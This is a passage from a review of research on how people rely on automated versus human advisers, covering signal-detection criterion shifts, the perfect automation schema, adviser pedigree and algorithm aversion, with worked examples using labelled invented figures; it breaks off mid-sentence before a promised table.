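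The best size for this shift depends on the aid's reliability. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formula for cases where both kinds of mistake are equally costly. If p is the probability that the signal is there, given what the aid has said, then:

best c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Bartlett and McCarley gave students an aid that was right 93% of the time and told them its accuracy. After the aid said "orange", p was therefore about 0.93. For someone with a d′ of 2, the best criterion was then ln(0.07 ÷ 0.93) ÷ 2, or about −1.29. After "blue", it was about +1.29, so the two criteria should have been about 2.6 apart.

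The students' criteria were 1.26 apart on average, roughly half the best distance. Two further experiments gave 1.33 and 1.27, even though the second of these awarded points for correct answers and deducted them for errors. Bartlett and McCarley cite three earlier studies that also found shifts that were in the right direction but too small. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this pattern "sluggish".

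With the aid, students were right about 90% of the time. Copying the aid on every image would have raised this to 93%, and someone with a d′ of 2 who shifted her criterion optimally would have reached about 95%. The students relied on the aid too little, which is called disuse, though they also copied some of its mistakes.

Bartlett and McCarley also warn that a shift in c doesn't prove that people adjust a criterion. Someone who tosses a coin whenever she disagrees with the aid will agree with it more often, which also shifts c. In the first experiment, this strategy came closer to the observed criteria than the optimal model did, but it predicted a lower d′ than students achieved. Bartlett and McCarley tested seven strategies, and none fitted both measures well. The shift is therefore safer to read as a description of how far answers lean toward the aid than as an account of how people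 decide.

### A pure label effect in these terms

If a label changed only how much people deferred to the aid, it would change the distance between their two criteria and leave their ability to read the evidence alone. Consider people with a d′ of 2 and an aid that is right 93% of the time, whether it says "present" or "absent". The machine label makes them shift their criterion further than the human label does:

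| Invented figures | Human label | Machine label |
|---|---|---|
| c after "present" | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| c after "absent" | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Errors when the aid is wrong | 31% | 42% |
| Errors when the aid is right | 7% | 4% |
| Errors overall | 8% | 6% |

People accept more wrong answers under the machine label but make fewer mistakes overall, because the aid is usually right and they had been underusing it. A researcher who tested only wrong advice would find more commission errors (cases where people follow wrong advice) and might wrongly conclude that the label made people worse at the task.

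To check that ability is unchanged, researchers have to calculate d′ separately for trials on which the aid said "present" and trials on which it said "absent". In this example, d′ is 2 in both sets under both labels. Across all trials, it would rise from about 2.8 under the human label to 3.1 under the machine label, because people use the machine-labelled aid's information more, although they see no better. If d′ within each set fell under the machine label, people might have taken the shortcut of looking less carefully rather than shifted their criterion.

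Accurate aids make this check difficult. In 100 trials, an aid that is right 93% of the time makes about seven mistakes, of which perhaps three or four are false reports of "present". Each participant's false-alarm rate after "present" is then calculated from only three or four images, so it will often be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. Bartlett and McCarley avoided this problem in their overall rates by adding 0.5 to each count. That correction matters little with 50 images, but it changes the rate a lot with three.

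### Advice before or after the first answer

In the judge–advisor task, people must examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they see any advice. The advice therefore can't replace that first look or influence what they notice during it. When the advice comes first, people have more opportunity to take shortcuts or anchor on it.

Asking for an answer first limits these processes but does not remove them. Participants who know that help is coming may give a careless first answer, and the adviser's number can still anchor their final answer. Answering first can also make people rely less on the advice, because they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given.

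There is little evidence that it matters whether people see advice before or after they answer. Dzindolet and colleagues compared the two orders only indirectly, because the outcomes also differed. Bartlett and McCarley, who displayed the aid's judgment for a second before each image, cite a 2006 study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on automation to a similar degree in either order. The effect of a label could still depend on the order. If people stop checking sooner when they trust the source, a machine label could increase errors when advice comes first and have little effect when it comes second. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning both the label and the order.

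If participants see the advice before they answer, researchers have no first answer from which to calculate weight of advice or a switching rate. They have to compare final answers between groups, or between each person's aided and unaided trials.

### Ratings, choices and reliance

Asking people how much they trust an adviser is easier than measuring what they do with its advice, but the two measures can give different results. Kares and colleagues' participants trusted the automated hiring system less than the human employee but rejected its shortlist about as often as the employee's. Rating an adviser also doesn't show how much people trust themselves.

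Asking people to choose between advisers can exaggerate small differences. If everyone in a study thinks a machine is very slightly more accurate than a person, all of them may choose the machine, even if they would give its advice a weight of 0.42 and the person's a weight of 0.40. According to Logg and colleagues, people are also attached to their own judgments and may endorse an adviser without acting on the advice. So when people choose between an adviser's estimate and their own, someone who rejects an algorithm might have rejected a human adviser as well.

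Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, traced a contradiction between two sets of studies to a difference in how they measured reliance. In the first set, people who forecast outcomes from several cues preferred algorithms until they received feedback on the outcomes, then preferred human forecasts. The second set, where people extended a series of past values, found the opposite. But the first set asked people to choose between forecasts, while the second measured how they used advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked for choices in the second kind of task too, the disagreement about feedback disappeared.

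Stated preferences can also fail to predict reliance within a single study. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Persuasiveness depended more on how far the advice lay from participants' own forecasts and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

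### One data set, several answers

Even without ratings or choices, the same answers can support different conclusions. Suppose ten people guess that the man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, then see advice of 170. For five of them the advice is labelled as human, and their final guesses are 140, 146, 152, 158 and 164. For the other five it is labelled as coming from a machine, and their final guesses are 140, 140, 140, 170 and 170.

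| Measure (invented figures) | Human label | Machine label | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of advice | 0.40 | 0.40 | No effect |
| People who moved at all | 80% | 40% | Aversion |
| People who adopted the advice whole | 0% | 40% | Appreciation |
| People who ended above 160 pounds | 20% | 40% | Appreciation |

The last row shows the results if the researcher had asked only whether the man weighed more than 160 pounds. Everyone would have first answered "no" and then received the advice "yes". With the human label, 20% would have switched, compared with 40% with the machine label. With five people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the same pattern could appear with five hundred per group.

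Which row matters depends on the decision that follows. If a clinic treats every patient above a cut-off of 160, moving someone's estimate from 140 to 158 changes nothing. The average weight is more informative for a bank setting the size of a loan, because any change in the estimate can change the amount. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results could honestly calculate any of these figures and report appreciation, aversion or no effect, so the plan registered before the experiment should specify the measure.

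## Do people expect more of a machine than of a person, and rely on it more?

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared reliance on automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students expected a machine to make far fewer mistakes than a person. But when they had to choose whose answers would earn them a reward, they were more likely to pass over the machine in cases where it could have helped them. The group had reported the experiments by 1999, when students probably pictured a "computer routine" as an ordinary program written for one job.

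Participants did the group's usual task of looking for a soldier in about 200 briefly shown photographs, taken at Fort Sill, a nearby army post. About half the photographs contained a soldier, sometimes well camouflaged. The aid gave a verdict on every photograph. It was described either as a "contrast detector", a program that scanned the picture for contrasts suggesting a human being, or as a previous participant.

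### Fourteen errors against forty-six

Before starting, students learned that their aid was not perfect, and they predicted how many errors it would make on the 200 slides. On average, they predicted 14.19 errors for the contrast detector (about 93% correct) and 46.17 for the previous participant (about 77% correct). Someone guessing blindly would make about 100 errors.

In their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues called this a strong bias toward automation. They contrasted it with earlier work, including a 1973 paper, that found people's first expectations of automation tended to be negative.

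"Bias" may be too strong a word, because the two aids differed in much more than being a machine or a person. The previous participant was an unnamed student, presumably with no training, who had looked at the same difficult pictures. The contrast detector was a program written for this one task, presumably because it worked. Forty-six errors may be a fair guess at how an ordinary student would do. The predictions don't show how students would have rated the program against a trained army observer. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, point out that the human aids in earlier experiments were not experts. When they described the human as an experienced colleague, participants trusted the human more than the machine.

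Later evidence also suggests that people consider what an adviser can do. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment. Both conditions held in the soldier search, so we would expect the students to think highly of the program even if they had no special faith in machines.

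### What the students had to choose

In the experiments that measured reliance, students recorded their answer for each slide and their confidence in it before they saw the aid's verdict, so they could only compare that verdict with their answer.

Students chose whether to rely on the aid only once, after all 200 slides. They could earn $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to decide whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. Some first learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Most students chose their own answers, including the 81% mentioned earlier who did so after learning that their aid was far more accurate. They preferred their own answers more strongly when the aid was the machine than when it was the other student.

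Students lost little money by choosing their own answers over the aid's. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 20. On ten slides, the student's answers would earn $4.00 on average and the aid's $4.50. A student could give up fifty cents to be paid for their own work without thinking the aid was worse. The experiments therefore show more clearly that students turned down the better bet than that they misjudged the aid.

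Students who received no error counts also could not easily tell how well the aid performed, because when it disagreed with them, they could not be sure who was right. If the student and the aid in this example never erred on the same slide, they would disagree 60 times. A student who trusted her own judgment might blame the aid for all 60, although it was wrong in only 20. That could explain much of students' general preference for relying on themselves. It doesn't explain why the preference was stronger when the aid was a machine, because a student could misread a human aid's disagreements in the same way.

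### The perfect automation schema

To explain the difference between the aids, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a perfect automation schema, an expectation that machines are nearly faultless. People know that other people make mistakes, so a human aid's mistake does not surprise them. When a machine makes a mistake, it violates their expectation, and their trust in it falls sharply, to below their trust in a person who has made the same mistakes. The schema would make people favour machines at first and reject them later.

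| Step in the explanation | Evidence in the soldier experiments |
|---|---|
| People expect few errors from a machine and many from a person | Measured, by the predicted errors |
| A machine's errors therefore stand out more than a person's | Inferred |
| Trust in the machine falls below trust in a person who made the same errors | Inferred |
| People judge the machine less useful than themselves | Partly measured, by the students' written reasons |
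| People pass over the machine more often than the person | Measured, by the coupon choice |

In the abstract of the 2002 article, the researchers write that they accounted for the discrepancy "by assuming" that people have the schema. Some later work treats this assumption as a finding. For example, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) credits the researchers who developed the idea with having observed that people with a stronger schema lost more trust after errors. But nobody had a way to measure the strength of a person's schema until 2015.

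High expectations also can't produce the reversal by themselves. Suppose students predict about 14 errors from the contrast detector and 46 from the previous participant, and the aid then makes 30. Students who revise their estimates halfway toward 30 will now expect about 22 errors from the machine and 38 from the person, so they should still prefer the machine. Those who revise all the way will expect 30 from each and should be indifferent. To end up preferring the person, students must overreact to the machine's errors, for instance by treating a few of them as proof that the program does not work. The explanation depends mostly on this overreaction, which the experiments did not measure. A separate test is needed to show whether people give up on machines faster than on people after the same mistake.

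One of the group's own results does not fit easily with the schema. In a study from 2000, summarised in the 2001 report, feedback on the contrast detector's superior performance reduced students' disuse of it, whether they received the feedback after each slide, at the end, or both. Feedback after each slide exposes every mistake the machine makes, so it might be expected to increase disuse if noticing those mistakes were the main cause. But the feedback also exposed the students' own mistakes, which outnumbered the machine's. The students may have overrated themselves at least as much as they underrated the machine.

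### Reasons other than accuracy

After choosing, students explained their choice in writing. In one experiment, only 23% of participants justified their disuse of the automated aid by writing that they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, which is the reason one would expect from the schema.

Other students had learned that they and their aid had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71% wrote that they would not earn more by relying on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues noted that the choice made no difference to the reward, and suggested that these students chose themselves because it gave them an illusion of control. That may be right, but choosing oneself should not count as disuse when the aid is no better.

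Many students felt morally obliged to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Among students with a human aid, 24 (43.64%) gave this kind of reason, compared with 9 (16.67%) of those with an automated aid, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). This makes sense if students felt that earning coupons with another student's answers meant taking credit for that student's work, but didn't feel this way about a program's answers.

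The difference makes the main result harder to explain. If fairness had been the only motive, students should have passed over the human aid more often, because their scruples applied mainly to people, but they passed over the machine more often. Perhaps they distrusted the machine enough to outweigh those scruples. The written reasons can't establish this, because students wrote them after choosing, and people often find respectable reasons for what they have already done. The percentages also depend on what other complaints students had. If many students with an automated aid had a different complaint, a smaller share would mention fairness even if just as many cared about it.

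Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, allow for such motives by distinguishing people who fail to notice that they have a choice, people who misjudge which option is better, and people who knowingly take the option with the lower expected outcome. A student who gives up fifty cents to be paid for her own work belongs to the third group. Telling her more about the aid's accuracy will not change her mind, because she already accepts that the aid is better.

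The coupon choice is therefore a poor measure of trust in accuracy, and the label also changes how fair the choice seems. Asking students to accept or reject the aid's verdict on individual slides would reduce this problem, since using a colleague's advice feels less unfair than taking pay the colleague earned. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, used a more natural arrangement, in which participants screened X-ray images while receiving advice from both an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants often failed to use good advice from either adviser, so people can neglect good advice without being particularly biased against machines.

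### When the machine answers first

Dzindolet's group also ran studies with no human label. In the coupon experiments, students had ignored the contrast detector too much, but when its verdict came first, they followed it too readily. Their error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right.

These figures are rates, so the number of mistakes also depends on how often the machine is wrong. The researchers gave different students detectors that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. If the average rates held for each detector, a student with a 90% detector would make about 23 errors by ignoring it when it was right (0.13 × 180 slides) and only about 5 by following it when it was wrong (0.27 × 20 slides). With a 60% detector, she would make about 16 errors by ignoring it and 22 by following it. A student with a very accurate detector could therefore make more errors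 by ignoring it than by following it, even though she was more likely to err on a slide where it was wrong. These counts are rough because the researchers used a signal-detection measure of error rather than a simple tally.

Students were told how accurate their detector was, but they did not rely more on the more accurate ones. This is not evidence for or against the schema, because a student who knows that her aid is right 60% of the time has no reason to expect perfection, and so none to feel let down.

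The timing of the verdict may not fully explain why these results differ from those of the coupon experiments. Accepting a verdict on one slide saves effort and doesn't require deciding who deserves the coupons. People could easily follow a machine too often on single slides and still refuse to let it earn their reward.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further machine-only studies, which came closer to observing the missing steps. Students at first considered the contrast detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors, unless the researchers had explained why it might make mistakes. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

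This fits the idea that people doubt the whole machine after an unexplained error but see an explained error as a known weakness. However, the studies didn't label any aid as human, so they show that trust falls after errors but not whether it falls further for machines. Students might have lost faith in a human aid just as quickly, and an explanation might have restored it just as well.

The same problem affects more recent uses of the schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still offers it as a possible reason why people underestimate aids that are good but imperfect. There is good evidence that people use such aids too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. The schema, however, suggests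 that a better aid should disappoint people less, because it makes fewer mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people adjust too little to any aid, as Bartlett and McCarley's students did, and so miss out on more when the aid is more useful.

### Measuring the schema as a personal trait

If the schema causes the loss of trust, people who hold it more strongly should lose more trust when a machine errs. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to test this in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. They divided the schema into high expectations of automation's performance and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust.

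The two halves of the schema were only weakly related, so people who expected a lot of machines did not necessarily think of them in all-or-none terms. All-or-none thinking was associated with larger drops in trust after errors, but high expectations were not. The researchers concluded that the all-or-none questions are probably the best measure of the schema.

This substantially changes the original idea. The 14 predicted errors are evidence of high expectations, which did not predict a loss of trust in the 2015 data. A student who predicts 14 errors has allowed for some failure and might react calmly to a fifteenth. All-or-none thinking is much closer to the overreaction that the explanation depends on, but the predictions don't measure it. High expectations do seem to matter for trust in general. They go with greater trust in machines among people working with simulated robots and among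 F-16 pilots asked about a system that automatically prevents crashes into the ground, while all-or-none thinking shows no such link.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) report in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* that the questionnaire had also shown poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same belief did not agree well with one another. This inconsistency adds noise that can hide a real relationship, so poor measurement might partly explain the missing link between high expectations and lost trust.

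Gibson and colleagues wrote new questions and obtained more consistent answers. But the new scale predicted people's views of a machine's trustworthiness, their intention to rely on it and their willingness to endorse its use only about as well as the old one. More consistent answers should normally improve predictions, so this suggests that the schema, at least as these questions measure it, has a limited influence on trust. Both scales cover only automation, so neither can show whether all-or-none thinkers are harsher on machines than on people, or would give up on a colleague after one mistake as quickly as on a program.

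## Does it matter whether the human adviser is called an expert or a novice?

The human adviser in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments was an unnamed student, which made it easy for a purpose-built program to look better. Researchers call the level of expertise attributed to an adviser pedigree, and can vary it by describing the adviser as a novice or an expert. In 1997 Javier Lerch, Michael Prietula and Carol Kulik reported that people trusted an expert system more than a human novice but not more than a human expert, so a researcher who compared the system only with the novice would have concluded that people favour machines.

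The machine was also presented as an "expert" system. If people trust an expert machine more than a human novice, they may simply prefer experts to novices. To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the adviser being a machine, an experimenter also needs a novice machine.

### Novice and expert machines in luggage screening

*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009) describes an experiment that Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2007. Participants completed 200 trials of a simulated luggage-screening task, in which they had to stop bags that contained contraband. Each had an adviser that was either a person or a machine, either a novice or an expert, and right either 70% or 90% of the time.

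Participants trusted experts more than novices, but how they used a machine's advice also depended on its accuracy. When the machines were right only 70% of the time, participants followed the one labelled an expert more at first, but followed the novice more by the end. They also thought the novice was more reliable, although both machines were equally accurate. They thought the expert machine was more reliable when accuracy was 90%.

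As in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, high expectations alone would not produce this reversal. To rank the novice first, participants had to count errors more heavily against the expert, perhaps because they felt misled by its description. But the expert and the novice here were both machines, so this overreaction need not be specific to machines. People might react the same way to a human expert who is wrong 60 times.

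Madhavan's (2005) doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability*, describes a luggage-screening experiment with the same three factors and compares machines with people. Participants depended more on novice machines than on novice humans. But once expert machines made errors, they followed them significantly less than they followed expert humans. So the label "expert" does seem to have hurt reliance on machines more than reliance on people.

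The trust ratings did not match this behaviour. Participants always rated machines as more trustworthy than humans, even though they followed the expert machine's advice less than the expert human's. Ratings alone would not have revealed the penalty for expert machines.

Spain concludes that participants forgave a novice machine's mistakes more readily than an expert machine's. But Madhavan, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, suggests that people with a novice machine were probably more sensitive to its "easy" errors, in which it missed a target they had easily spotted. They had expected little of a newly developed machine, and an obvious miss would have confirmed their low opinion.

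Both accounts could be true. People might excuse a beginner for missing a knife in a cluttered bag but not for missing one in plain view. Spain cites a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which a machine's errors damaged trust more on tasks that people find easy than on hard ones. That doesn't show that errors on easy tasks damage trust in a novice machine more than in an expert one. An experimenter could test this by having novice and expert machines make the same errors on easy and hard tasks, then checking which errors made people stop following each machine.

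### What a machine's description does by itself

Other researchers have varied how expert a machine is said to be, without including a human adviser. In an experiment by Spain (2009), 115 participants searched simulated radar images for hidden enemy targets, with help from a machine described as an expert or a novice. The description influenced how much they trusted the machine and how often they followed it, particularly when the images were poor. Participants with the expert machine also had a lower threshold for answering "present" and reported more targets that were not there.

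Such effects can fade as people see how the machine performs. In a 2008 study by Mayer, which Spain summarises, participants read a description of an automated warehouse system that led them to expect good, poor or standard performance. Those who expected good performance depended on the system more than those who expected poor performance, but the difference lasted only through the first session.

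Even an unflattering description can increase trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, an experiment from the 2010s, 40 students screened 400 luggage images for knives. Madhavan told one group only that they would have an automated aid. The other group read how the aid worked and that it was newly developed and had yet to establish its credibility. That description is close to calling the aid a novice, yet trust averaged 6.90 in the informed group and 5.59 in the other. When the aid was right 70% of the time, the informed group also agreed with more of its "no knife" verdicts (74% against 63%).

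If an experiment describes a human expert with a paragraph of credentials but calls the machine only "an AI", people may trust the AI less because they know less about it. The two descriptions need to be equally detailed as well as equally favourable.

### An AI ranked between an expert and a novice

In an online experiment reported in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) had participants do a simulated medical X-ray task with support from an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant had only one adviser and worked through three phases, in which the support was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. The researchers measured how much participants said they trusted the adviser, how reliable they thought it was and how far their behaviour showed trust.

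Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and they ranked the three in the same order for reliability. Trust formed in the first phase, fell when the adviser made mistakes and recovered when the support was perfect again. Behaviour and perceived reliability changed in the same way. The researchers found no difference in how much participants forgave the three advisers.

The order of expert, AI and novice comes from the two ratings. The researchers' abstract reports the rise, fall and recovery in behaviour but does not rank the advisers on it. The result is therefore good evidence that people think less of an AI than of an expert, but much weaker evidence that they would take less of its advice. In Kares and colleagues' hiring experiment, a similar difference in trust did not carry over to participants' choices.

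Under the perfect automation schema, people would trust an AI more than a human expert at first and lose more trust in it after errors. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues found neither pattern in *Imperfect Automation Schema*. They instead inferred an imperfect automation schema, in which people consistently trust an AI less than a human expert but lose and regain trust in the two in the same way.

The new name can mislead because it suggests a low opinion of machines in general. Participants trusted the AI more than the human novice, so their preference was specifically for human experts. The finding about forgiveness is also less certain than the one about initial trust, because a small experiment can miss a real difference.

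The experiment's main strength is that it changed the human adviser's label while keeping the task and the AI the same. That change alone moved the human from above the AI to below it. Comparing separate studies could not show this as clearly, because they differ in many other ways.

### When a human and a machine disagree

In all these experiments, participants had one adviser. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which a pilot had to choose between two. In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. Their automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller told the second pilot to descend. He followed the controller, so both planes descended, and they collided.

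In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2012) studied a similar choice with 40 participants, who selected a route for a military convoy. A human aid gave explicit guidance, an automated map supplied other information, and the researchers varied the risk. Pearson and colleagues report that participants relied more on the automation when the risk was higher, but question the result because the sample was small and the human's recommendations may have been inconsistent across trials.

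Pearson and colleagues gave a version of the task to 126 students at North Carolina State University. The map showed where bombs had exploded and where the enemy was active, which made one of three routes look safest and served as an implicit recommendation. An intelligence officer recommended a second route in a 30-second video, and the third route had no recommendation. Students chose the officer's route slightly more often than the one that looked safest on the map, but the difference was not statistically significant.

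The students' ratings suggest the opposite of Lyons and Stokes's result. In a second paper from 2016 with the same design and sample size, *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn report that students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, and that those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. But they measured perceived risk with a single question after the choice, whereas Lyons and Stokes varied the risk. Students who believed the officer's warning may therefore have thought the mission riskier because of it. The workload questions also had low internal consistency (0.49).

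The average ratings also can't show which adviser students trusted more. Students rated their trust in the officer and their trust in the map on different questionnaires, and the two papers report the same averages for different measures. For example, one paper lists 67.4 as the average for trust in the human, while the other lists it as the average for workload.

These experiments also varied more than the source of the advice. The officer stated his recommendation, whereas students had to work out the map's recommendation themselves, and Pearson and colleagues concede that the map "was not true automation". The two advisers also favoured different routes, so students may have been choosing a route rather than an adviser. An experimenter could fix this by having each adviser recommend each route equally often.

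In *Who's the real expert here?*, Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019) used the convoy task but controlled each adviser's pedigree, meaning how expert it was said to be. Participants trusted the human more, and this preference reversed only when the machine's pedigree was far greater. Trust also strongly predicted which adviser they relied on. In the 2023 X-ray study, by contrast, an AI with no such advantage still beat a novice.

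Showing people one adviser can produce different results from showing them two that disagree, even when their beliefs are the same. A person who sees one adviser mainly compares it with herself, while a person who sees two compares them with each other. Suppose she cannot tell which of two routes is safe, and believes that the human is right 80% of the time and the machine 75%. If she sees only one adviser, she should follow either one, because both are better than guessing, and the experimenter will find no difference between the labels.

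Suppose she sees both and they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the human is right and the machine wrong in 20% of all cases (0.80 × 0.25), while the machine is right and the human wrong in 15% (0.20 × 0.75). The human is therefore right in 57% of disagreements. She should side with the human every time, so a five-point difference in expected accuracy produces a 100-point difference in reliance.

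Conflict experiments help predict what a pilot will do when a controller and an automated system disagree. They could be badly misleading for a hospital that plans to replace a human adviser with an AI, because the hospital needs to know how doctors will respond to the AI alone.

### How much pedigree explains

Differences in the human adviser's stated expertise could explain why older and newer studies disagree. The older studies compared machines with ordinary participants and found high expectations of machines, while the newer ones used experts and found the opposite. Hou and Jung's line-length experiments fit this explanation well, since they produced both results by changing the labels.

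People also seem to imagine a wider range of advisers when they read "human" than when they read "machine", as Hou and Jung's comparison of six labels suggested. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national-security decisions, found that, with one exception, respondents' confidence varied more for human advice than for AI advice. If people do imagine a wider range of human advisers, the choice of human label will often determine an experiment's result.

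A 2023 experiment with physicians is harder to reconcile with the pedigree account, under which advice labelled as a radiologist's should be rated at least as highly as advice labelled as an AI's. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, each physician reviewed eight cases with advice labelled as coming from one or the other. Both the radiologists and the other physicians rated the advice labelled as the AI's more highly, according to AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

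| Experiment | Machine compared with a novice or ordinary participant | Machine compared with a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Lerch and colleagues, 1997 | Trusted more | Not trusted more |
| Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002 | Expected to make fewer errors, but chosen less often | No comparison |
| Madhavan, 2005 | Trusted more and followed more | Trusted more, but followed less after errors |
| Rieger and colleagues, 2023 | Trusted more | Trusted less |
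| Physicians' X-ray experiment, 2023 | No comparison | Advice rated higher |

How expert the adviser was said to be explains the ratings in the middle column well. People rated the machine above a novice or an ordinary participant in every experiment that made the comparison, from expert systems in the 1990s to AI in 2023, with one partial exception. In the 2019 convoy experiment, people leaned toward the human unless the machine had far better credentials.

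The ratings in the right-hand column are inconsistent, and the human's expertise cannot explain why, because the human was an expert each time. The machine's expertise might, since Madhavan's participants rated machines that included a self-declared expert, whereas the 2023 X-ray task had a single AI. But the tasks, the participants and what people understood by a machine also differed.

Expert status also doesn't explain the coupon choices in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, where students passed over the machine more often than a human with no expert status. People's opinion of an adviser is only one influence on whether they use it. The German research institute IWM (2026) describes studies by Ehrhardt in which people often saw AI as less trustworthy and riskier than human experts but still preferred it in some situations.

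In a study of health advice reported in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026), participants trusted a human nurse more than AI sources, as the pedigree account would predict. But whether the advice seemed intuitively right mattered at least as much as who gave it.

### What novice and expert machines would add today

The 2023 experiment had two human pedigrees but only one AI, so its result has at least two explanations. People may judge every adviser by its expertise and assume that an AI falls somewhere between a novice and an expert. Or they may think an AI fairly expert but trust it less because it is a machine. The invented ratings below show how both could produce the same order:

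| Trust out of 100 (invented figures) | Only expertise matters | People also mark machines down |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 70 | 70 |
| AI, no stated pedigree | 55 | 55 |
| Human novice | 40 | 40 |
| Expert AI | 70 | 60 |
| Novice AI | 40 | 30 |

The first three rows are the same in both columns, so an experiment needs labels from the last two rows to tell the explanations apart. If only expertise matters, developers could close the gap with human experts by showing that their system is as good. If people also discount advice because it comes from a machine, a gap would remain even after users accepted that the system was an expert.

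A full design would also help explain why findings about errors disagree. Madhavan found that people followed expert machines less than expert humans once the machines had erred, while Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave an AI and a human expert equally. An AI described as an expert might lose more trust than one described simply as an AI, which would reconcile the two results. An experimenter could test this by giving novice and expert advisers of both kinds the same sequence of correct and incorrect advice, and recording participants' ratings and behaviour before, during and after the errors.

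It is hard to make "novice" mean the same thing for a person and a machine. A human novice has had little practice and may improve during the session, while a novice machine is more likely to sound like a new product that nobody has tested properly. Before the main experiment, researchers could ask a separate group how many errors they expect from each adviser, and adjust the descriptions until the predictions are similar for the two novices and for the two experts.

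## Do people give up on a machine faster than on a person after the same mistake?

The perfect automation schema predicts that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. Madhavan's results fit this prediction, but those of the 2023 X-ray experiment don't. The results of other experiments also conflict.

The question is hard to answer partly because "faster" can mean that trust in the machine falls by more than trust in a person, or that it ends up lower. People who trusted the machine more to begin with can lose more trust in it than in a person and still trust it more.

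### Betting on a model that has made mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well past business students had done compared with their classmates. Most first saw 15 forecasts from the model, the human or both, depending on their group, along with the true results. A control group saw none. Participants then chose whose forecasts for ten more students would decide their pay, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In the other two studies, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

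The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four, this held even among people who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the human's mistakes did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

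In four of the five studies, however, "the human" was the participant. People may prefer to be paid for their own work, as many of Dzindolet and colleagues' students did. The last study, with 354 participants, removed this motive by offering a choice between the model and an earlier participant, who was a stranger. These people bet on the model more often than those who had chosen between it and themselves, but seeing its forecasts still made them less likely to bet on it.

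Even this study did not test reactions to the same mistake, because the model and the stranger made different forecasts. The model's errors were smaller on average, which makes the reaction to them more surprising. But participants had also expected more of the model, and higher expectations alone can make confidence fall more sharply.

### How far trust should fall

Suppose a person expects a machine to be right 93% of the time and a human 77%, roughly what Dzindolet and colleagues' students predicted. She holds each belief as firmly as if it rested on 20 past observations. She then watches each adviser answer 40 questions and get 32 right, or 80%. If she simply averages her expectation with what she has seen, her new estimates are:

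machine: (20 × 0.93 + 40 × 0.80) ÷ 60 = 84.3%

human: (20 × 0.77 + 40 × 0.80) ÷ 60 = 79.0%

Her estimate for the machine falls by almost nine points, while her estimate for the human rises by two. She applied the same rule to both and still expects the machine to be more accurate, but a researcher who looked only at the changes in her estimates might conclude that she judged the machine more harshly for the same errors.

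Holding either belief more or less firmly would not put the machine below the human. Only a drop below the human needs a further explanation, such as her counting the machine's errors more heavily, and the extra weight would not have to be large. If she counted each of the machine's eight errors as one and a half, her estimate for the machine would fall to 50.6 ÷ 64, or 79.1%, about level with the human. If she counted each error twice, it would fall to 74.4%.

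Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in their last study how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth. The actual rates below follow from the average bonuses:

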